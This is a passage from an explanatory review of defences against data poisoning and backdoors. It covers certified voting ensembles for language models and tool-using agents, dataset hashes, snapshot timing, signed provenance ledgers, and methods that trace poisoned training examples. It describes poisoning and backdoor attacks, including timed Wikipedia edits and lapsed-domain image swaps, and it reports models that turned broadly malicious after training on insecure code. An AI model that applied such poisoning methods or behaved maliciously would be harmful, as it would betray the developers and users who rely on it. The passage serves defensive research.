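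Another approach is to drop examples with isolated gradients during training. In *Not All Poisons are Created Equal*, Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman (2022) argue that when an attacker can change images only slightly, just some of the poisoned images end up with gradients close enough to the target's to matter, and those images move away from the rest of their class. They report that the method greatly reduced the success of two attacks, gradient matching and bullseye polytope. They also prove that training proceeds much as it would on the full dataset, but this doesn't rule out attacks that cluster poisoned examples to avoid isolation.

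Strong augmentation changes the training images more than cropping and flipping do, for instance by blending pairs of images and their labels. This can disrupt the attacker's carefully chosen pixel changes. In adversarial training on poisons, the developer repeatedly creates poison against the current model and trains the model to classify the targets correctly anyway. Both methods may fail if the attacker adapts, as random crops and flips failed against gradient matching.

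### The lethal dose conjecture

Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, proposed a general answer to how much poison any defence could tolerate. Suppose the most efficient learner needs $n$ clean examples to classify an input accurately. The conjecture is that with a training set of $N$ examples, no defence can tolerate more than a constant multiple of

$$\frac{N}{n}$$

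poisoned ones. With 50,000 examples and a task that takes 1,000 to learn, the limit would be some multiple of 50. At that dose, a random sample just large enough to learn from would contain one poisoned example on average.

Wang and colleagues proved the conjecture for three kinds of problem, but it remains unproved in general. In the easiest, the learner already knows which inputs belong together and only has to learn which label goes with each of $k$ groups. This takes on the order of $k$ examples, and poisoning about $1/k$ of the training set defeats any defence. In the hardest, the labels of $m$ inputs are unrelated and the learner has to memorise them all, so poisoning about $1/m$ of the training set is enough. In the third, each class has a bell-shaped distribution.

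If the Lethal Dose Conjecture is true, partition aggregation is close to the best possible defence. A developer can divide $N$ training examples into $N/n$ parts of $n$ examples, each just large enough to train a good model, and the models' vote then tolerates a number of poisoned examples proportional to $N/n$. Models that learn from less data therefore improve the guarantee. Wang and colleagues achieved this with better augmentation. On CIFAR-10, their models needed half as much data for the same accuracy, which doubled the number of poisoned images the ensemble could tolerate. On traffic signs, that number more than tripled. Unlike augmentation used as a defence on its own, this improvement holds even if the attacker knows about it.

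The conjecture is about changing one chosen prediction. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) argues that it overestimates the power of attacks on overall accuracy, because an attacker may need different poison for different test inputs and can't always combine it into one set.

### Guarantees for language models

A language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens many times in a row, and a change to one token affects all the later ones. In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, Ghitu and Wicker (2026) adapted partition aggregation to this setting. They distinguish stability, where an attacker can't change the output at all, from validity, where an attacker can't make the model produce a particular harmful output. Many changes to a sentence are harmless, so validity is often the more useful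 guarantee.

A guarantee against a particular harmful token can also be much stronger than a guarantee that the output won't change. Suppose 100 models vote on the next token, with 40 votes for A, 35 for B, 20 for C and 5 for a harmful token. An attacker can change the winner by switching three votes from A to B. To make the harmful token win, the attacker has to take at least 23 votes from A and B combined, which leaves the harmful token with 28 votes and A and B with 26 each.

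Their largest test used an agent that chooses which software tool to call. They divided 50,000 training examples into 500 parts and fine-tuned a copy of a 1-billion-parameter model on each. The ensemble chose the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model before fine-tuning. For the median test case, an attacker would have to change at least 249 examples, or 0.5% of the data, to make the agent call a different tool. That number is almost the maximum possible with 500 models.

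The main computational burden comes when the agent is in use. The ensemble took 150 seconds to respond on one graphics processor, compared with 0.3 seconds for a single model. Running the models in parallel on enough processors could remove the delay but would not reduce the total computation. Fine-tuning only the last three layers made the ensemble about six times faster, but accuracy fell to 54% and the median certificate to 163 examples.

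Guarantees for open-ended text were weaker. Ghitu and Wicker divided a set of human preferences between answers into 20 parts and trained three models of 1 to 4 billion parameters. With one changed example, the basic method certified about the first six tokens of an answer against any change. With nine, it certified less than one token on average. For one model, adding a run-off, in which the models vote again between the two leading tokens, raised the share of prompts with a certified first token at nine changes from 46% to 62%. Validity certificates covered more tokens, 20 to 25 with one change and 8 to 9 with nine.

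The ensembles also weakened attacks too large for the certificates to cover. Ghitu and Wicker altered 10% of the preference data to make models mention a chosen person, company or subject. For one model and one company, the attack's success rate was 49% without an ensemble and 6% with one, and the rate also fell in every other combination they tested. A majority vote probably helps because it leaves out any word that fewer than half of the models would add.

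None of these certificates covers pretraining. All 500 copies in the tool experiment started from the same pretrained model, so a backdoor in that model could control every vote. To certify a pretraining run against 250 poisoned documents, a developer would need at least 501 separately pretrained models. If those models split the 260 billion tokens used for a 13-billion-parameter model, each would get about 520 million. At 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough for a model with only 26 million parameters.

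Splitting the corpus into a few large parts might still help in practice. If a developer pretrained five models on separate parts, an attacker would have to plant the backdoor in three of them to control a majority. The gibberish backdoor of Souly and colleagues would take nearly as many documents in each part as in the whole corpus, so the attacker would need about three times as many in total. This estimate extrapolates from one simple behaviour, and the certificate for five models covers only two changed documents. Splitting the corpus would also do little against poison meant to degrade the model in general. In the law of Halder and colleagues, the poison's share of the tokens determines the damage, and that share would be about the same in every part.

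## Tracing and protecting where training data comes from

A developer who can't recognise poisoned text or pictures can still check where each item came from, whether anyone has changed it since, and who put it in the training set. Unlike content filters, these checks don't depend on what the poison looks like, so making it resemble ordinary data doesn't help an attacker evade them. They fail if the source already contained poisoned data when the developer first recorded it.

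### Content hashes

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint. The same file always gives the same fingerprint, but changing a single pixel in an image file gives a completely different one. Cryptographers design these functions so that nobody can build a second file with the same fingerprint as a given one.

The makers of datasets that list web addresses can use hashes against split-view poisoning, in which an attacker buys lapsed domains and swaps the images:

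1. While building the dataset, the maintainer downloads each image $x_i$ and computes its hash, $h_i = H(x_i)$.
2. The maintainer publishes the hash next to the image's address and caption.
3. Later, a user downloads whatever the address now serves, $x_i'$, and computes $H(x_i')$.
4. If the result differs from $h_i$, the user discards the image.

Checking images against their original hashes blocks swapped images completely, but it also rejects any image that a site has resized, cropped or saved in a new format. Carlini and colleagues compared the original files of CC-3M, a 2018 dataset of 3.3 million images, with what the same addresses served in 2023. About 2.9 million images were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. A user who checked hashes would have thrown away 62% of the available images. Nearly all of those were probably harmless, since the researchers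 had found no sign of an attack on CC-3M.

A perceptual hash changes little when an image is resized or compressed, so checking images with one would keep more of the data. COYO-700M includes perceptual hashes. However, an attacker can alter a poisoned image until its perceptual hash matches the original's, so this check doesn't stop a deliberate attack.

The six datasets that added hashes after the researchers' warning are CC-3M, Conceptual 12M and four LAION collections. LAION had earlier published hashes of each entry's address and caption, but these can't show whether the image has changed. Hashes help only if someone checks them. Two older face datasets, PubFig and FaceScrub, already had hashes, but Carlini and colleagues examined the six most popular download scripts for each and found only one per dataset that could verify them. Checking is optional even in img2dataset, the most popular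 download tool.

A matching hash shows only that an image hasn't changed since the maintainer computed the hash. If the image was already poisoned by then, the poisoned version will pass the check. This is a particular risk when maintainers add hashes years after collecting the addresses and haven't kept the original images, because they have to hash whatever the addresses serve at that point.

### Random and delayed snapshots

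Hashes don't help with Wikipedia, whose articles are supposed to change. Carlini and colleagues proposed two defences against malicious edits timed to get into a snapshot.

Wikipedia could copy its articles in random order. Editors of the English edition take 2.5 hours on average to undo vandalism. If a snapshot takes 24 hours and the attacker can't predict when the program will reach an article, the chance that a single edit is live at the right moment is about

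$$\frac{2.5}{24} \approx 10\%$$

An attacker who can time an edit to within an hour of the copy succeeds about 32% of the time. The 6.5% estimate for timed edits is based on more cautious assumptions. An attacker with several accounts could raise the 10% figure by repeating the edit.

Alternatively, Wikipedia could hold a snapshot for a day and apply any corrections that trusted moderators make in the meantime. It would exclude other users' edits, since an attacker could use the delay to delete good text. Extending the window from five minutes to a day would raise the share of vandalism that editors catch from 50% to 90%.

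With both measures, a false edit has to survive longer. They do little against a plausible falsehood in an article that gets little attention, which may survive for months, and nothing against text that was false from the page's creation.

### Signatures and records of who changed what

A developer can filter a dataset carefully and still train on poisoned data if someone alters the files between filtering and training. To detect this, the developer needs a record of the approved data that an intruder can't change without being noticed. *AI Data Security* (2025), by the US National Security Agency and five partner agencies in the US, Australia, New Zealand and the UK, describes a system for keeping such a record.

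The agencies' approach relies on digital signatures. A hash shows whether a file has changed, and a signature also shows who approved the file, because only the holder of a secret key can produce that signature. The agencies want organisations to sign the original data and have each person sign the changes they make, including for data used in fine-tuning and preference training. If a developer crops or resizes an image and keeps the result, it should go into the database as a new entry, with a note of what changed.

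The database itself should be an append-only ledger, which means that people can add entries but can't alter old ones unnoticed. A common way to build one is to include the previous fingerprint in each new one:

$$g_t = H(g_{t-1},\, e_t)$$

Here $e_t$ describes the change made at step $t$. If someone rewrites entry 40 of 100, every fingerprint from the 40th onwards changes, and the last one no longer matches the signed copy. The agencies advise checking the database's certificate before every training run. If the check fails, the developer should stop the run and search the whole database for changes.

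Post-training data is the best place to start tracing sources, because most of it comes from private sources and recording who wrote each example is feasible. Banerjee and Aarne suspect that companies vet this data less rigorously than web data because they expect attacks from the public internet and underestimate the threat from insiders. Banerjee and Aarne also recommend signing saved copies of the model, since an attacker could otherwise replace the trained parameters without poisoning the data.

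Signatures don't stop a trusted employee from signing poisoned data, but they leave evidence of who did it unless that person can override the controls.

Public datasets often lack far more basic records. The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of researchers who audit AI training data, examined more than 1,800 text datasets in 2023. It found that popular hosting sites left out the licence more than 70% of the time and had error rates above 50% in the licences they did list. A licence doesn't show where data came from, but a site without accurate licence records is unlikely to have a reliable history of a dataset's contents.

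### Tracing a bad output to its source

When an attack succeeds, the developer has something that filters lack: an input that sets it off. Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022), in *Poison Forensics*, used such an input to work back to the poisoned training examples in an image or malware classifier. Their method repeatedly rules out innocent data:

1. For each training example, calculate how the network's last layer would change if training pushed its answer towards "no idea", meaning equal probability for every class.
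2. Split the examples into two groups according to these changes.
3. Fine-tune a copy of the model to answer "no idea" on one group while keeping its answers on everything else.
4. Test the copy on the attack input. If it is at least as confident in the attacker's answer as before, that group is innocent and can be set aside.
5. Split the remaining examples and repeat until no more can be ruled out.

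In one test on CIFAR-10, the model's average loss on the attacker's answer was 0.09, which corresponds to a probability of about 91%. The loss fell to 0.02 (98%) after a copy of the model unlearned a group of clean training examples, but rose to 6.91 (0.1%) after it unlearned a poisoned group. Working with groups helps because scores for single examples can miss poison whose effects overlap. Influence functions, which produce such scores, identified less than 69% of the poison in the same setting. On ImageNet, they hadn't finished running after 15 days on four processors.

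Shan and colleagues tested their tracing method on nine combinations of attack and dataset, including bullseye polytope and gradient matching attacks. In each, at least 98.4% of the examples it flagged were poisoned, and it found at least 96.8% of the poisoned examples. No trace took much more than three and a half hours. In one backdoor attack, the few poisoned examples the method missed had contributed little to the attack. Repeating the attack without them lowered its success rate by only 0.08%, compared with 1.02% when the same number of poisoned examples were removed at random.

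Attempts to evade the method mostly made the attacks less effective. Moving the poisoned examples closer to clean data cut one backdoor's success rate from 99.5% to 28.3%, and about 96% of the examples the method flagged were still poisoned. But poisoned examples usually made up 10% of the training data in these tests, far more than an outsider could place in a web corpus.

*Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for tracing a misclassified input back to the participants who caused the error. Such methods typically need the server to have stored information about the participants' updates.

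### Tracing in language models

The simplest way to trace a language model's output is to search the training data for the same words. OLMoTrace, which Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025) built for models with public training data, does this across trillions of tokens. For each word in an answer, it finds the longest run of text starting there that also appears in the training data, then discards any run contained in a longer one.

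Exact matching is easy to defeat. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) found that OLMoTrace often failed to rank the true source of longer code snippets first after someone renamed the variables. Exact matching also can't find the source of a response that never appeared in the corpus, as in the *Winter Soldier* experiments. But if the developer knows a backdoor's trigger phrase, an ordinary text search should find the poisoned documents that contain it.

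Other methods compare training examples by their effects instead of their wording. In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) calculated compressed gradients for all 939,343 examples in a post-training dataset in about an hour on eight processors. They tested the method on models that had become broadly malicious after training on insecure code. Their score ranked an insecure example above a secure one 86.5% of the time for a Mistral model and 60.4% for a Qwen model, compared with 50% for guessing.

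This can be useful for filtering. Removing the 20% of examples most aligned with unsafe answers reduced the success of one automated attack on safety training by up to 22%. But it is much too imprecise to identify individual bad examples. Even at 86.5%, an average of 135,000 out of a million clean examples would score higher than a given bad one.

Tracing methods vary widely in how well they identify deliberately poisoned data. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) used a fine-tuning set of 5,000 examples, 5% of them backdoored, and identified the backdoored examples almost perfectly by tracing gradients through the model's internal representations. Methods based on ordinary parameter gradients did poorly because the clean and poisoned examples were so similar. In *Correct, Don't Delete* (2026), 159 (23%) of the 685 examples that a tracing method ranked highest were benign. For pretraining data,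 *Under the Influence* (2026) found that the examples influence functions pick out are relevant on average but don't always have the property the researchers were looking for.

*Beware What You Autocomplete* (Gao, Quan and colleagues, 2026) introduces CodeTracer, a tool that doesn't use gradients because developers rarely store them. It starts from a report of unsafe code written by a coding model. A language model describes the flaw, a search finds the 500 training files with the most similar code, and the language model judges whether each file has the same flaw. CodeTracer missed at most 3% of the poisoned files among 80,000 clean ones, whereas the 2022 method by Shan and colleagues missed 17–89%. Each trace took under a minute and cost about $0.33.

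The false alarm rate is reported as 0.00, but in one case that represents 40 clean files. There were only 20 poisoned ones, so about two thirds of the flagged files were clean. That is acceptable if the developer only wants to delete the flagged files, which did reduce the attack's success to 3% or less, but it isn't accurate enough for accusing the people who wrote them. CodeTracer looks for files with the same flaw as the reported output, and a careless programmer may have written such a file without affecting the model. Someone could also invent a bad output and report it to get a rival's code removed, which is why Gao and colleagues suggest that a person review the reports.

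Tracing identifies a training example, but the developer needs the records described above to find out who supplied it. Outsiders usually can't trace examples or see those records, so they can't easily check claims of poisoning. One such claim, reported by Banerjee and Aarne, is that in 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator backdoored the model DeepSeek R1 by placing text in public code repositories.

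### What governments ask for

The 2025 guidance by the NSA and its partners is voluntary. It treats three kinds of web dataset separately:

| Kind of dataset | Advice to its makers | Advice to its users |
|---|---|---|
| List of web addresses | Publish hashes and regularly check the addresses for changes | Discard anything that fails the hash check |
| Scheduled snapshot | Copy pages in random order, or freeze edits until someone has reviewed them | Use only snapshots that a trusted party has verified |
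| General web crawl | None specific, as there is no trusted original to compare with | Trust an item only if many sites carry it, and avoid such data without the resources to check it |

Most of this follows from the known attacks, but the advice on web crawls is weak against an attacker who runs many sites, as the Pravda network does, and can make a claim appear on all of them. The agencies also suggest adding clean data so that it outnumbers the poison. Souly and colleagues later found that this hardly helps against backdoors, although it should reduce general damage to a model. The agencies advise buyers of datasets and models to ask for a certificate that the data contains no known poison, but such a certificate can't cover poison that nobody has found.

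The European Union has made some of these precautions a legal duty, though it doesn't apply yet. Article 15 of its AI Act requires high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, to have measures against data poisoning where appropriate. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that an amendment published in July 2026 moved the start date for many high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For others, the rules start in 2028, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by the Slovenian regulator AKOS.

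The Act also requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. This rule has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and developers of older ones have until 2 August 2027 to comply. HaystackID's *Council Clears the AI Act Rewrite as the Enforcement Clock Keeps Ticking* confirms that the amendment did not change those dates. The summaries are meant mainly to help copyright holders and others with a legitimate interest, and the Act's preamble suggests listing the main data collections. Such a summary could show that a developer used Common Crawl, but not whether 250 particular pages were in it.
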